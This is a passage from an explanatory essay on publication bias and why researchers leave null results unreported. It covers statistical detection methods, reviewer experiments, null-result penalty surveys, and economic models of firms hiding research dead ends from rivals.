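Some authors keep analysing until something is significant, and others publish a null result but build the abstract around a minor significant one. Both practices lower the 4% estimate, so it also shouldn't be read as the share of null studies that get published. These practices probably help explain why the estimate is so much more extreme than the threefold gap in the first TESS cohort.

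Meta-analysts apply the same reasoning to a single body of research, but they estimate more of the inputs from the data. *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* (Schimmack, 2026) describes a common version, in which a computer finds the values of three unknowns that best fit the published results: the average effect, how much the true effect varies between studies, and the chance that a null result is published relative to a significant one. If the best fit implies 50 null results alongside 50 significant ones, but only 25 null results were published, the relative chance is 0.5. The method relies on the strong assumptions that true effects follow a bell curve and that every null result has the same chance of being published, whether its p-value is 0.06 or 0.60.

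### Funnels and curves

A funnel plot is a graph of studies' estimated effects against their precision. Large studies cluster near the average and small ones scatter widely on both sides, so the points should form a symmetrical funnel. A small study needs a large estimate to be statistically significant, so if null results are missing, the small studies that remain will mostly show large effects and one side of the funnel will look empty. Statistical tests can measure this lopsidedness, and some methods use it to estimate what an extremely precise study would find. But a funnel can be lopsided even when no studies are missing. For example, the small studies may have used a more intensive treatment that works better.

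Other methods use only the significant results. A p-curve shows how their p-values are distributed between 0 and 0.05. If there is no real effect and nobody has p-hacked, the p-values spread evenly over that range, whereas a real effect makes very small ones more common. Simonsohn (2025) says in *P-curve works in practice* that he and his colleagues developed the method to help rule out selective reporting as the sole explanation for a set of significant findings. A p-curve doesn't estimate how many null results are missing.

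Z-curve, a method Schimmack helped develop, is meant to detect hidden studies from the published ones. It converts the significant p-values into Z scores and estimates what mixture of low-power and high-power studies would have produced them. Many barely significant results suggest that most of the studies had low power, and such studies should also have produced many null results. The method then compares the expected share of significant results with the share among the published results.

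Researchers dispute whether p-curve is sound. In *On the Poor Statistical Properties of the P-Curve Meta-Analytic Procedure*, Morey and Davis-Stober (2025) advise against using its tests because they lack properties a sound test should have. Simonsohn largely accepts the mathematics but denies that the flaws matter in practice. Differences in statistical power between studies may be a bigger practical problem. According to *is z curve just another p curve* (2026), a post on the Replication Index blog, p-curve implied that 91% of the replications in a large psychology project should have succeeded, but only 36% did.

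### How well the methods perform

Researchers can test these methods by simulating studies, hiding some of the results and checking whether the methods detect that they are missing. Schimmack did this for six tests of bias under 5,184 combinations of conditions. The simulated bias was severe, with about 70% of null results missing, but averaged over all conditions, no test detected it even 80% of the time.

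Performance depended heavily on whether the simulated data matched a method's assumptions. With 100 studies, the three-unknown selection model detected the bias 77% of the time under favourable conditions. The rate fell to 37% when some null results were more likely to appear than others. When 60% of the significant findings were false positives as well, it fell to 5%, about what the test would give if there were no bias. Under those same conditions, z-curve detected the bias 6% of the time with 100 studies and 33% with 1,000. Failure to detect publication bias is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

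Correcting for selective publication can increase the error. In one of Schimmack's examples, the true average effect was zero, and selective publication had inflated the published average to 0.13 standard deviations. Because the true effects had an unusual spread, the selection model wrongly estimated a surplus of null results and raised the average to 0.17.

Z-curve gave more reliable confidence intervals. Its 95% intervals for the amount of bias contained the true value 97% of the time, while the selection model's did so only about half the time. Schimmack has a stake in this comparison, and took the simulation design from an earlier study that had validated z-curve's intervals.

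Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe (2025), in *Living Synthetic Benchmarks*, warn that researchers who invent a method often test it on data that suit it. They combined four earlier sets of simulations into a shared benchmark and used it to compare methods that correct the average effect for publication bias. Every method except RoBMA, which averages over several models of publication bias and which Bartoš helped develop, often found a significant effect where none existed. For the other methods, a significant result after correction was therefore weak evidence that the effect was real, though a non-significant result was more informative. The benchmark is a fairer test than most, but its conclusions depend on whether real literatures resemble the simulated ones.

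Different corrections for publication bias can give different answers on real data. *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026) started from an uncorrected average effect of −0.14 and found that the estimated bias depended substantially on the method. In *Adjusting for Publication Bias in Meta-Analysis*, McShane, Böckenholt and Hansen (2016) recommend using selection models mainly to see how the average changes under different assumptions about the missing studies. That seems to be the right use for them, because a reader can be fairly confident in an effect that remains when the assumed bias is severe, while the published studies are weak evidence for an effect that disappears when the assumed bias is mild.

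The methods sometimes find little sign of bias. In Schimmack's reanalysis of 74 meta-analyses in applied psychology, even the most sensitive test detected bias in only 11% of them. That alone would prove little, but the z-curve estimate of the average inflation in the share of significant results was also small, at about 7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0 to 14).

### Which idea failed?

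Estimates are much less certain for social priming, the idea that subtle cues can change people's behaviour without their noticing. Schimmack applied z-curve to 862 results. Null results appeared to be 41% as likely as significant results to be reported, but anything from 14% to 100% was compatible with the data. This implies about 700 missing null results, with a range from none to about 3,000.

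Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether a faint smell of cleaning fluid makes people tidier. Under the most severe bias that fits the data, the average priming effect shrinks to 0.07 standard deviations, but the effect of any one cue could plausibly lie between −0.69 and 0.83. Even if the psychologist knew that exactly 700 null results were missing, they still wouldn't know whether any of them involved cleaning fluid, or which laboratory to ask.

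These methods look for irregularities across many published results, and a new idea may have no published results. If three teams have tried the breathing exercises, found no effect and told nobody, there are no Z scores to add up and no funnel plot to inspect. A fourth team would find no papers, just as if nobody had tried the exercises.

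## Why do researchers leave failures unreported?

The three teams that tried the breathing exercises may have told nobody because each had already learned what it wanted to know, not because they had anything to hide. Experienced researchers accumulate private knowledge of failed attempts, as Lee notes, and it helps them judge which ideas are worth pursuing. Writing a paper would teach the team little and would mainly help other people, and it would take up time that someone on the team could spend on other work.

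### What a write-up is worth to its author

*Dealing with the positive publication bias* describes a hypothetical scientist in a clinical laboratory who also checks the quality of tests, explains results to doctors, teaches students and handles the laboratory's finances. If this scientist expects journals to reject a negative result, writing it up seems a waste of effort, so they spend their available time on a positive result instead. Whether they write up a result depends on how long the paper takes, how likely a journal is to accept it, how much credit it brings and what else they could do with the time.

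Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a paper takes 100 hours to write and see through review, whether its result is strong or null. A strong result has a 60% chance of acceptance and earns one unit of credit if published. A null result has a 45% chance and earns half a unit. For the same 100 hours, the strong result therefore earns 0.6 units on average and the null result 0.225. A researcher who has both will write up the strong one first, and may never get to the null one if strong results keep coming.

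A new study is a weaker alternative to writing up the null result. Suppose the study takes 300 hours to run and has an even chance of a strong result, and the researcher will write it up only if the result is strong. It then yields an average of 0.3 units for 350 hours of work, or about 0.09 per 100 hours. Writing up the null result yields more than twice as much per hour because the data are already in hand. Starting a new study is better only if the researcher thinks the null result has less than about a 17% chance of being accepted.

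Given these numbers, a self-interested researcher permanently abandons a null result only if they keep having better papers to write or if journals seem almost certain to reject it. They don't consider the work that publishing it would save another team, because they gain nothing from that.

### How reviewers judge the same methods with different results

Several experimenters have tested whether journals are hostile to failed experiments by giving reviewers the same study with different results. For *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) sent a short manuscript to 75 guest reviewers of a journal that championed behaviourist psychology. It described a fictitious experiment on whether preschool children who are given toys for solving puzzles lose interest in the puzzles once the toys stop. Almost all behaviourists denied that rewards had this effect.

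All the reviewers read the same introduction and methods. One group saw data that supported the behaviourist view. For another, Mahoney swapped the labels and data of two curves, so that the same figure contradicted it. A third group saw no results at all, and the last two saw ambiguous data with a discussion that leaned one way or the other. The 67 reviewers who replied gave these average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 6:

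| What the reviewers saw | Methods | Scientific contribution | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results supporting their view | 4.2 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Results contradicting their view | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| No results | 3.4 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| Mixed results, favourable discussion | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Mixed results, unfavourable discussion | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

The manuscript also contained a mistake that Mahoney had overlooked. It said the researchers had divided eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. Of the reviewers who read unwelcome results, 71% pointed this out, compared with 25% of those who read welcome ones. Since the mistake was real, the bias lay at least partly in reviewers being too lenient toward results they welcomed.

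Each group had only about 13 reviewers, so these figures are rough. They are also only indirect evidence about null results, because Mahoney's "negative" data showed a clear effect in a direction the reviewers disliked. The mixed data were closer to a null result, and the manuscripts reporting them received the lowest recommendations.

Emerson and colleagues later ran a similar experiment with a true null result. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) reports that 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals read one of two versions of a clinical trial, identical except that the main finding was positive in one and showed no difference in the other. The reviewers were significantly more likely to recommend the positive version. They also scored its methods higher and found more errors in the other version, though the methods were the same. The size of the bias is less certain.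 Discover's *Do peer reviewers prefer significant results* describes a more recent field experiment with dummy submissions, which found that reviewers prefer significant results, but not by a huge margin.

### The null result penalty

Authors act on what they expect reviewers to do. *The Null Result Penalty* (Chopra, Haaland and colleagues, 2022) measured those expectations among economists. Of 14,087 researchers invited from 200 leading institutions, 480 completed the ten-minute survey. Each read short descriptions of four studies, loosely based on real ones, and estimated the chance that a named journal would publish each study.

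In one description, professors gave $8,000 in aid to 594 of 1,188 students from low-income families and checked how many finished a degree. Half the respondents read that the aid had raised the completion rate by 6.6 percentage points, and the other half read that it had raised the rate by 1.1 points. Both versions gave the same sample size and a standard error of 2.9 points, so only the larger effect was statistically significant.

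Across all the descriptions, respondents estimated that a null result lowered a study's chance of publication by 14.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.2). They also rated the null studies 0.37 standard deviations lower in quality and 0.33 lower in importance, and expected other researchers to judge them slightly more harshly than they did. Editors penalized null results about as much as PhD students did, although only about 35 respondents were editors.

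Two possible reasons for penalising null results do not fit well with what Chopra and colleagues found when they told some respondents what experts had predicted. The first is that journals want to publish surprises and most null results are unsurprising. If so, a null result should have been penalised less when experts had predicted a large effect, but its estimated chance of publication fell by a further 6.3 points. The second is that readers take a null result as a hint that something went wrong in the study. If so, the penalty should have shrunk when experts had predicted no effect, and it did not. These comparisons are less precise than the main result.

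Part of the penalty looks like a statistical mistake. In a second experiment, 95 graduate students and early-career economists rated how precisely each study had estimated its effect. They rated the null studies 1.27 standard deviations lower, even though the precision was identical. In the student aid example, the 95% confidence intervals are equally wide, running from about 1 to 12 points for the significant result and from about −5 to 7 for the null one.

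The 14-point penalty is too small to explain why so many null results never reach a journal. It is a quarter of the estimated chance of publication, so the economists surveyed must have put that chance at about 57% for significant results and 43% for null ones. With a 43% chance, a researcher with time to spare should still write up a null result. But the economists were judging sizeable, well-designed studies, and researchers may be more pessimistic about their own. More than half of the researchers who told Franco and colleagues why they had abandoned null results thought the results had no chance of publication. This belief can sustain itself, because when researchers don't submit null results, journals have few to publish and other researchers see few in print.

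### Lack of time

Most unpublished medical studies are never submitted to a journal. Song, Loke and Hooper (2014), in *Why Are Medical and Health-Related Studies Not Being Published?*, reviewed 54 reports of surveys in which investigators gave their reasons for not publishing. The share of unpublished studies that had never been submitted ranged from 55% to 100%, with a median of 85%.

Investigators tend to blame a lack of time, as did many of the researchers with unshared registrations on the OSF. *Barriers towards the publication of academic drug trials* followed up trials approved by the Danish Medicines Agency. For 20 unpublished trials, 11 investigators mentioned unfinished data analysis, 11 a manuscript still in preparation and nine a lack of time. One said that the results were interesting, but that other parts of the job had become more demanding since the trial began. People who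 change jobs face a similar problem, and the longer they leave a dataset, the longer it takes to remember what is in it.

Springer Nature's *Challenges in publishing null results in a journal* reports that, among researchers who had kept null results to themselves but thought such results important to share, only 20% were concerned that publishing them took too long.

An offer of free labour is a better test than a questionnaire of whether lack of time keeps results unreported. Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues offered economists research assistants, and 14 of the 88 teams expressed interest, but the assistants recovered no extra results. If a shortage of hours for routine work had been the main obstacle, the offer should have helped. However, it came eight or nine years after registration, when many authors had probably moved on, and an assistant can't make an author interested in an old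 project.

### Doubt about what went wrong

Researchers in the physical sciences also leave failures unreported because they don't know why an experiment failed. Datacc, a service run by university libraries in Lyon and Grenoble, surveyed French researchers about their negative results in 2021 (2022 by some accounts). The 310 respondents included chemists (26%), physicists (22%), engineers (20%) and environmental scientists (13%) (Rascol, 2023, *l'incubateur des résultats négatifs de la recherche*). Of those surveyed, 81% had produced relevant negative results and 75% were willing to publish them, but only 12.5% had had the opportunity (Library Learning Space, 2024).

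These figures may overstate how willing researchers are to publish and how often they have nowhere to do so. Saying in a survey that one would publish takes no effort, and a researcher can lack the opportunity because no journal will take the paper or because there is no time to write it. Herbet and Léonard (2021), in *Datacc, une plateforme pour les chercheurs en physique et chimie*, acknowledge that some researchers who saw the results suspected that the respondents cared more about the subject than most.

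Herbet and Léonard, who worked on the survey, report that researchers mainly lacked time and found negative results hard to interpret and present. A chemist whose reaction yields nothing may wonder whether the hypothesis or the method was wrong, and how to write a paper about an unexplained failure. Some researchers also fear that reporting failures would save their competitors time. Respondents named 25 journals in which they had published negative results, but mostly by including them in papers that focused on positive ones.

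The doubt is reasonable, and resolving it takes more experiments. If the null result in the made-up example needed another 100 hours of checks, its value would fall from 0.225 units per 100 hours to about 0.11, barely better than starting a new study. Authors also have reason to expect closer scrutiny, since reviewers in both Mahoney's and Emerson's experiments found more faults when the result was disappointing.

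### When significance has little to do with it

In some fields, null results may be no more likely to go unpublished than other results. Jeremy Fox makes this argument on Dynamic Ecology, drawing on a 2003 study in which Julia Koricheva asked people who had written ecology theses in Finland and Sweden why some of their chapters had never become papers. Most said they had lacked the time or moved on to other topics. They hardly ever mentioned non-significant results, and when Koricheva counted those results, they were no more common in the unpublished chapters than in the published ones. Journals that had rejected chapters had usually objected to the design, the analysis, the writing or a lack of novelty.

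Fox also cites a 2026 survey of experimentalists in social science. They had dropped most of their unfinished projects during early data analysis, mainly for lack of time. They had dropped others because the results seemed uninteresting or needed follow-up experiments. No project submitted to a journal had gone unpublished because it lacked a significant result.

Koricheva's count is the stronger evidence because it doesn't rely on what authors say about their motives, but it covers thesis chapters, which are already written. Most null results in the TESS experiments were never written up, so the two findings are compatible. The social science survey covers the stage before writing, but it relies on self-reports, and a researcher who calls a result uninteresting may feel that way because it was null.

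Fox also argues that a lopsided funnel plot is not enough evidence to assume publication bias on a topic. In two of the most lopsided plots from a collection of 467 ecological meta-analyses, the asymmetry seemed to come from one or two prolific laboratories whose average effects differed from everyone else's. This is a good reason to distrust such plots. The estimate by Briggs and colleagues for political science may also warrant caution because, unlike the TESS findings, it too is inferred from published papers.

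### What a welcoming journal could change

If a journal had accepted every null result that researchers in the first TESS cohort wrote up, seven more null studies would have been published, raising the published share from 21% to 35%. If researchers had instead written up null results as often as strong ones, and journals had published the same fraction of those write-ups as before, the share would have risen to about 56%. That estimate is probably a little high, because researchers may have left their weakest studies unwritten.

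The promise would also have persuaded some authors to write up their results, especially those who had thought them unpublishable. The number depends on how much those authors value a paper in such a journal. In the made-up example, certain acceptance by a journal that earns a tenth of the usual credit is worth 0.1 units for 100 hours' work. That is less than half the value of a 45% chance at half a unit. An author who has changed jobs and needs another 50 hours to make sense of the old data would do better to start a new study.

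## When does a researcher gain by hiding a dead end?

Researchers who never get round to writing up a failure would usually lose nothing if others heard about it, but a company racing a competitor to a new drug could lose a lot. Suppose the company has learned that a promising way of attacking a tumour can't work, and its competitor is still spending money on the same approach. As long as the competitor keeps going, it won't be competing with the company's next project.

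In *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, the economists Akcigit and Liu (2016) build a model and argue that firms keep dead ends secret because they benefit when competitors work in the wrong direction. An earlier draft (2013) sets out the mathematics and an example from the drug industry, though the published article may have revised the figures.

### Two firms and a fallback

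In the model, two firms start work on the same risky line of research. *The Role of Information in Competitive Experimentation* (Akcigit and Liu, 2011), an even earlier version, gives certain approaches to curing HIV or cancer as examples. After an unpredictable amount of time, a firm either finds a very valuable drug or learns that the line is a dead end for both firms.

The firms can also fall back on a safer line, such as a small improvement to an existing drug. It is sure to succeed eventually, but the prize is smaller. A firm can work on only one line at a time, and the first firm to succeed on a line takes the whole prize for it.

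A firm finds out when its rival succeeds, because the rival has to patent a drug to profit from it, but the rival can hit a dead end and switch to another line of research without disclosing either. A firm that has heard nothing from its rival for a year can't tell whether the rival is still working on the risky line or gave up on it months ago.

Suppose firms A and B are equally fast, and A finds that the risky line is a dead end. A will move to the safer line in any case, so it only has to decide whether to tell B. If it does, B moves to the safer line too, and A wins that race half the time. If A says nothing, B carries on with the dead end. Half the time, A finishes the safer project before B discovers the dead end. The other half of the time, B joins A on the safer line, and each is then equally likely to win, because outcomes arrive at random in the model and A's earlier work gives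 it no advantage. By keeping quiet, A raises its chance of winning from 50% to 75%.

In the drug example, the stronger firm has about a 6.5% chance of reaching an outcome in any month, and the weaker one about 2.6%. The safer line is worth $24 million after expected research costs. With these figures, Akcigit and Liu's formulas imply that the weaker firm can expect about $6.6 million from the safer line if it announces a dead end and $11.1 million if it keeps quiet. The stronger firm can expect $16.4 million if it announces and $20.8 million if it keeps quiet.

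If the safer line is worth nothing, A loses nothing when B stops wasting time on the dead end, so A has no reason to hide it. A might still not report it, because writing it up takes work, which Akcigit and Liu leave out of the model.

*Rewarding Failure*, by Guerra, Parisi and Sawicki, describes start-ups that stake everything on one approach, run out of money when it fails and stop competing. Such a firm has no next project to protect, but what it learned is still valuable to others. If there are ten possible routes to a vaccine and only one works, ruling out one route raises the chance for each of the others from one in ten to one in nine. The failed firm can't easily earn anything from that improvement.

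### How silence becomes evidence

Firm B can learn something from A's silence, because A would have announced a success. The longer B hears nothing, the more likely A has found a dead end and moved on.

Let *λ* be A's discovery rate, *t* the time since the race began, and *μ*₀ the probability at the start that the risky line is good. If the line is good, A is silent only if it has had no outcome, which has probability e^(−*λt*). If the line is bad, A is also silent if it has found the dead end, switched to the safer line and not yet succeeded there. In that case A has had exactly one outcome, which has probability *λt* × e^(−*λt*). Silence is therefore 1 + *λt* times as likely on a bad line as on a good one.

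Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in light of evidence, weights each possibility by how likely it was at the start and how well it explains the silence:

*μ*(*t*) = *μ*₀ / (*μ*₀ + (1 − *μ*₀)(1 + *λt*))

which simplifies to

*μ*(*t*) = *μ*₀ / (1 + (1 − *μ*₀)*λt*)

In the drug example, one risky line in six is good, so out of 600 such races, 100 would be on good lines and 500 on bad ones. Suppose the stronger firm is the silent rival. After 36 months, it would still be silent in about 10 of the races on good lines and about 161 of those on bad lines. The weaker firm can't tell these 171 races apart, so it should put the chance that its line is good at about 6%, down from 17% at the start, 10% after one year and 7% after two.

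Akcigit and Liu assume that good and bad lines of research take equally long to produce an outcome, so the weaker firm learns nothing from its own lack of results. In a field where bad ideas fail quickly, a year without an outcome would be encouraging and would partly offset the bad news implied by the rival's silence.

A success on the safer line can reveal more than silence does. If the stronger firm patents an improvement to an old drug, the weaker firm can infer that its rival has abandoned the risky line. The stronger firm does that only after finding a dead end or seeing someone else succeed there. Since nobody has announced a success, the line must be a dead end.

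Without any such news, the weaker firm gives up on the risky line after 36 months. By then, an outcome on that line has about a 5.6% chance of bringing in $1.4 billion, worth $79 million on average. The chance to try the safer line afterwards adds about $8 million. The total equals the safer line's $87 million prize, so any further silence makes switching the better choice. The stronger firm keeps going because silence from a slower rival is weaker evidence against the line. After the same 36 months, it still puts the chance that the line is good at about 9%.

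### What the secrecy costs

In the model, secrecy causes two kinds of loss. The more obvious one occurs when a firm keeps working on a line that the other firm knows is a dead end. When this happens, the duplicated work lasts an average of 9.6 months for the weaker firm and 11.4 months for the stronger one.

The other loss comes from abandoning the risky line too early. In almost 12% of the simulated races, the weaker firm gives up after 36 months without news, and about one in 18 of the lines it gives up on is good. If the firms shared their failures, a lack of news would mean only that neither had found anything, so the chance that the line is good would still be one in six, and both firms should keep working on it.

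For each successful drug, the two firms together spend 14.9 years on risky lines, compared with 11 years if they shared everything. The average research cost per risky drug is $499 million with secrecy and $382 million without it. Giving up early reduces the time spent on risky lines, so the extra years come from work on dead ends the other firm had already found.

These figures come from a model, not from measurements of waste in the drug industry. Akcigit and Liu chose the model's settings to match industry data, including an average development time of 10 to 15 years and an average cost of $480 million, so the figures with secrecy are close to the real ones by design. The figures without secrecy are an estimate of what sharing would save, and they depend on the assumption that a dead end for one firm is a dead end for the other. But drug companies often test similar compounds, not identical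 ones. If one company's compound is toxic, a similar one may still be safe and worth testing, so the estimated saving is probably too high.

The saving from sharing failures is also much smaller than the draft's introduction suggests. Akcigit and Liu write there, citing an industry report, that most of the cost of developing a drug arises because firms repeat each other's early failures. In their own example, sharing those failures saves 23% of the cost. In the 2011 version, they claimed only that most of the cost comes from failed attempts, which could be true even if no firm ever repeated another's work.

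Secrecy can cause a large loss even when a firm gains almost nothing from it. Suppose the safer line is worth only $1 after research costs. A firm that hides a dead end then gains less than 20 cents, but together the firms lose $19.3 million, or 12% of what they would earn if they shared everything. If the safer line is worth $10 million, the loss is 13%. The loss changes so little because it depends mainly on how much the rival spends on the dead end, not on how much the other firm gains by hiding it.

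Nearly all of this loss comes from continued work on dead ends. When the safer line is worth $1, giving up too early costs the firms only about $24,000. However, the calculation leaves out patients, who may wait longer for a drug when a firm abandons a good line.

The $1 result shows that the harm from secrecy can be far greater than the gain, but not that real firms would keep secrets for such small sums. If the only advantage of silence were 20 cents, almost any reason to disclose would outweigh it, including a scientist's wish to be helpful.

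### Paying firms to report dead ends

Since each firm gains much less from secrecy than the two lose together, a fairly small payment could persuade either firm to disclose. Akcigit and Liu propose that both firms deposit money with a neutral third party. The first firm to report and prove a dead end receives a payment from the other's deposit, and both then move to the safer line of research.

The payment has to make up for the head start that the reporting firm gives away, and it has to discourage delay. A firm that hides a dead end for a few months risks having its rival report first, and would then have to pay the rival instead of being paid. Both firms will join only if they expect to do at least as well inside the scheme as outside it.

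If the safer line is worth $10 million, the smallest payments that meet these conditions are $4.7 million when the weaker firm reports and $1.8 million when the stronger one does, and they recover a loss of $22 million. If the safer line is worth $1, payments of 50 cents and 20 cents are enough to recover $19.3 million.

Real payments would have to be larger, because these amounts cover only the lost advantage and not the work of documenting a failure. The firm would also have to prove that the line of research was a dead end. Akcigit and Liu assume that its research data would be enough, much as a mathematician can prove that something is impossible. That may be realistic for a large clinical trial, but a chemist who doesn't know why a reaction failed has no such proof. The right payments also depend on details of the model, such as each firm's discovery rate, so Akcigit and Liu do not present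 the scheme as practical.

Firm A would have trouble selling the information to firm B, because a buyer can't judge what information is worth without seeing it, and has no reason to pay after seeing it. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this difficulty in 1962, and economists now call it Arrow's information paradox.

The problem is especially bad for dead ends. If A had good news about the risky line, it would patent the drug, so an offer to sell news would suggest that the news was bad. B could use that hint without paying, but couldn't rely on it, because a firm that had found nothing might make the same offer to scare its rival away from a good line. B would want to see the data first, and then it would no longer need to buy them. The third party avoids this problem by holding B's money before anyone has found anything.

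Guerra and colleagues point out that requiring firms to disclose failures without payment could cause a different problem, because firms that can learn from others' failures for free may delay their own research and let someone else go first.

### When the prize is credit

University scientists mostly compete for credit instead of profit, but several of the model's assumptions still roughly hold. *Prisoner's science* describes a priority rule that gives all the credit to the first to report a discovery, although in practice a runner-up often gets some. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022), which models a similar race, assumes only that a rival's earlier publication reduces the credit for similar findings. It also uses scientists as an example of competitors who can't see each other's negative results.

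Scientists are less secretive about their current work than the firms in the model. Jerry Thursby and colleagues surveyed 7,103 university researchers in nine fields, and in seven of them most researchers disclosed results before publication, according to Digital Scholarship's *Prepublication Disclosure of Scientific Results*. Some do so to deter competitors, according to Physics World's *most researchers disclose their results before publication*. This makes sense if rivals choose another problem when they hear that someone else is ahead. But only about 6% share early ideas before they are sure the results are valid, so a rival may hear about an idea only once it has worked.

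The shared fallback is the assumption that fits science worst. In the model, a firm that learns of a dead end always moves to the one other line of research, where it becomes a competitor. A scientist who drops a project usually has many others to choose from, and may pick one that nobody else is working on.

In the earlier made-up example, a null paper took 100 hours to write and earned an average of 0.225 units of credit. Suppose two equally fast scientists are working on the same dead end. One of them discovers that it is a dead end and has a fallback project worth one unit to whoever finishes first. If the other scientist is certain to choose the same fallback, staying silent raises the first scientist's chance of winning by 25 percentage points, which is worth 0.25 units. That is slightly more than the null paper earns, and it takes no writing. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that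 the other scientist will choose the same fallback, silence is worth just 0.025 units, and publishing is better for anyone with 100 hours to spare.

Strategic silence should therefore be most common where a few groups use the same methods and would all turn to the same next problem. Interviews in *How Do Scientists Define Openness?* are consistent with this. Researchers in crowded areas, such as biomedical work with animals, felt pressure to withhold materials or share them selectively because they feared others would take their ideas. Plant scientists worried less about this. One biologist said that in most basic science only a handful of people could follow the work anyway.

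Scientists also compete for jobs and grants, so they could have a reason to let a rival waste time even if the two would never work on the same project again. A postdoctoral researcher might gain from a competitor's lost year when both apply for the same post. The benefit is probably small in a large field, because one person's delay barely changes anyone else's chances.

A published failure can earn a scientist some credit. Akcigit and Liu note that some academic fields already publish impossibility proofs, which they compare to patents for dead ends. An ordinary null result usually earns less credit, but even a modest amount rewards disclosure, as the payment in their scheme does.

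### Do scientists hide failures from rivals?

Scientists do hide promising work. Akcigit and Liu give the example of Andrew Wiles, who worked in secret on Fermat's Last Theorem for eight years and published an old paper every six months so that colleagues wouldn't guess what he was doing. When referees found a mistake in his first proof, he refused to release it because someone else might have used his ideas to complete it. The failed proof was still valuable because it could be repaired. Wiles's silence is therefore weak evidence that scientists hide dead ends, which are useful to a rival only as a warning.

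The Polymath Project took the opposite approach in mathematics. On Timothy Gowers's blog, 27 mathematicians worked on a problem in public. They posted more than 800 comments, including many false starts, and solved a more general version of the problem in 37 days. Akcigit and Liu credit this speed to nobody repeating another person's failed idea. That probably helped, but so would having 27 people on the same problem, and we can't separate the two effects from one success.

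Some of the French researchers surveyed by Datacc feared helping their competitors, though that doesn't mean they hid results. In the 1990s, David Blumenthal and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,200 American life scientists about their behaviour. More than 410 had delayed a publication by over six months in the previous three years, and 28% of those had done so to slow the spread of undesired results, according to slides by Krimsky (2018). That is about one in 20 of everyone surveyed. Blumenthal (1997) concluded that withholding results was not widespread, but was more common among the most productive and entrepreneurial faculty.

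That last finding fits the idea that people hide more when they have more to lose. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) reaches a similar result in a model of AI laboratories, where those that have made the most progress withhold verifiable findings more often. But productive scientists also have more results to withhold and more contact with companies, so Blumenthal's finding doesn't establish their motive.

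An "undesired" result may be one that a sponsor wants to hide, rather than a dead end that a scientist is hiding from a rival. *Industry-University Collaborations in Canada, Japan, the UK and USA* (Kneller, Mongeon and colleagues, 2014) explains that the survey's category was meant to include delays imposed by sponsors. It describes how Boots Pharmaceutical tried to stop researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, from publishing a study that found its thyroid drug no more effective than cheaper generic versions. The company had an obvious reason to hide this from doctors and patients, whether or not a competitor would have wasted research as a result.

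A follow-up survey in 2006 helps to separate sponsors' interests from scientists' own. According to Kneller and colleagues, 5% of life scientists with industry funding reported a delay of more than six months intended to hold back undesired results, compared with 1% of those without industry funding. If competition between academics were the main reason for such delays, we would expect a smaller difference. But scientists with industry funding may also work in more competitive areas, so sponsors may not account for all of the difference.

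Fear of embarrassment gives scientists another reason to hide failures. *Challenges in publishing null results in a journal* reports that among researchers who valued sharing null results but had not shared their own, 21% were concerned that their peers might view them negatively, 16% that they would feel embarrassed or like a failure, and 13% that publishing would harm their careers. Nine percent said that their institution or funder did not permit them to share null results.

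The 1% figure may be too low, because scientists may not admit to holding back results and the question covered only delays, not results that never appeared. Even a figure several times higher would be small compared with the 65% of null studies in the first TESS cohort that researchers never wrote up. The two figures measure different things in different fields, but the gap is so large that hiding failures from rivals probably explains only a small part of the file drawer in universities. It could explain much more in industry, where a competitor's wasted year can be worth millions of dollars and publishing a failure earns a company very little.

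## Do hidden failures make other researchers repeat them?

An unreported failure causes wasteful duplication only if someone else would try the same idea, would have found a report of the failure, would have believed it, and would have changed course because of it. If any of these conditions is false, a report would not have saved anyone work, though it could still have made the published evidence more accurate.

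In the breathing example, the second team would probably have found a report of the first study, but that study was too small to justify giving up the idea. A warning about a method can be easier to act on. Anyone planning to use a strong laser in Duffy's magnet can check for the false signal she described, whatever they think of her original question.

### How many teams try the same dead end

A simple calculation shows how much reporting could matter. Suppose that *N* teams would each try an idea that can't work, one after another. Each failure becomes public with probability *s*, and once one is public, no later team tries. The first team always tries. The second tries only if the first failure stayed hidden, which has probability 1 − *s*. The third tries only if both earlier failures stayed hidden, which has probability (1 − *s*)², and so on. Adding these up gives the average number of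 teams that try:

1 + (1 − *s*) + (1 − *s*)² + … + (1 − *s*)^(*N* − 1) = (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*) / *s*

With ten teams, the average number of failed attempts is about 4.5 if 20% of failures become public and 1.7 if 60% do. In the first TESS cohort, roughly 20% of null results and 60% of strong results were published. One team has to fail before others can learn from it, so an average of about 3.5 attempts are needless at the 20% rate and 0.7 at the 60% rate.

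This is an illustration, not an estimate of real waste, and the answer changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Situation | 20% become public | 60% become public |
|---|---|---|
| Ten teams, one after another | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| Two teams, one after the other | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Ten teams, in two waves of five | 6.6 | 5.1 |
| Ten teams, but only half of the reports persuade others to stop | 6.5 | 3.2 |
| Ten teams, and 30% of unpublished failures spread by word of mouth | 2.3 | 1.4 |

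Reporting failures prevents less repetition when teams work in parallel. If teams work in waves of five, the first five all fail before any of them can read about the others, so better reporting spares only the second wave. Slow publication has a similar effect, because a report that takes three years to appear can't help anyone who starts in the meantime.

Informal talk already prevents some repeats, which reduces the benefit of publishing failures. Raising the share of failures that are published from 20% to 60% prevents 2.8 attempts when teams learn only from publications, but 0.9 when 30% of the unpublished failures also spread by word of mouth. Newcomers and isolated groups would probably benefit most from publication, since they hear the least gossip.

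How much work gets repeated depends heavily on how many teams are interested in the same idea. That number is hard to find out, because people who would have tried an idea leave no record of it. Many ideas may attract only one team, in which case nobody repeats the failed experiment.

### What researchers say they have done

At the end of 2024, the scientific publisher Springer Nature surveyed 11,069 researchers about null results. According to *What 11,000 researchers said about null results*, the company's summary, 68% of those who had obtained null results had shared them in some form, but only 30% had submitted them to a journal. So more than a third of this group had shared their null results without submitting them to a journal. A literature search would miss many of these results, though a well-connected colleague might still hear about them.

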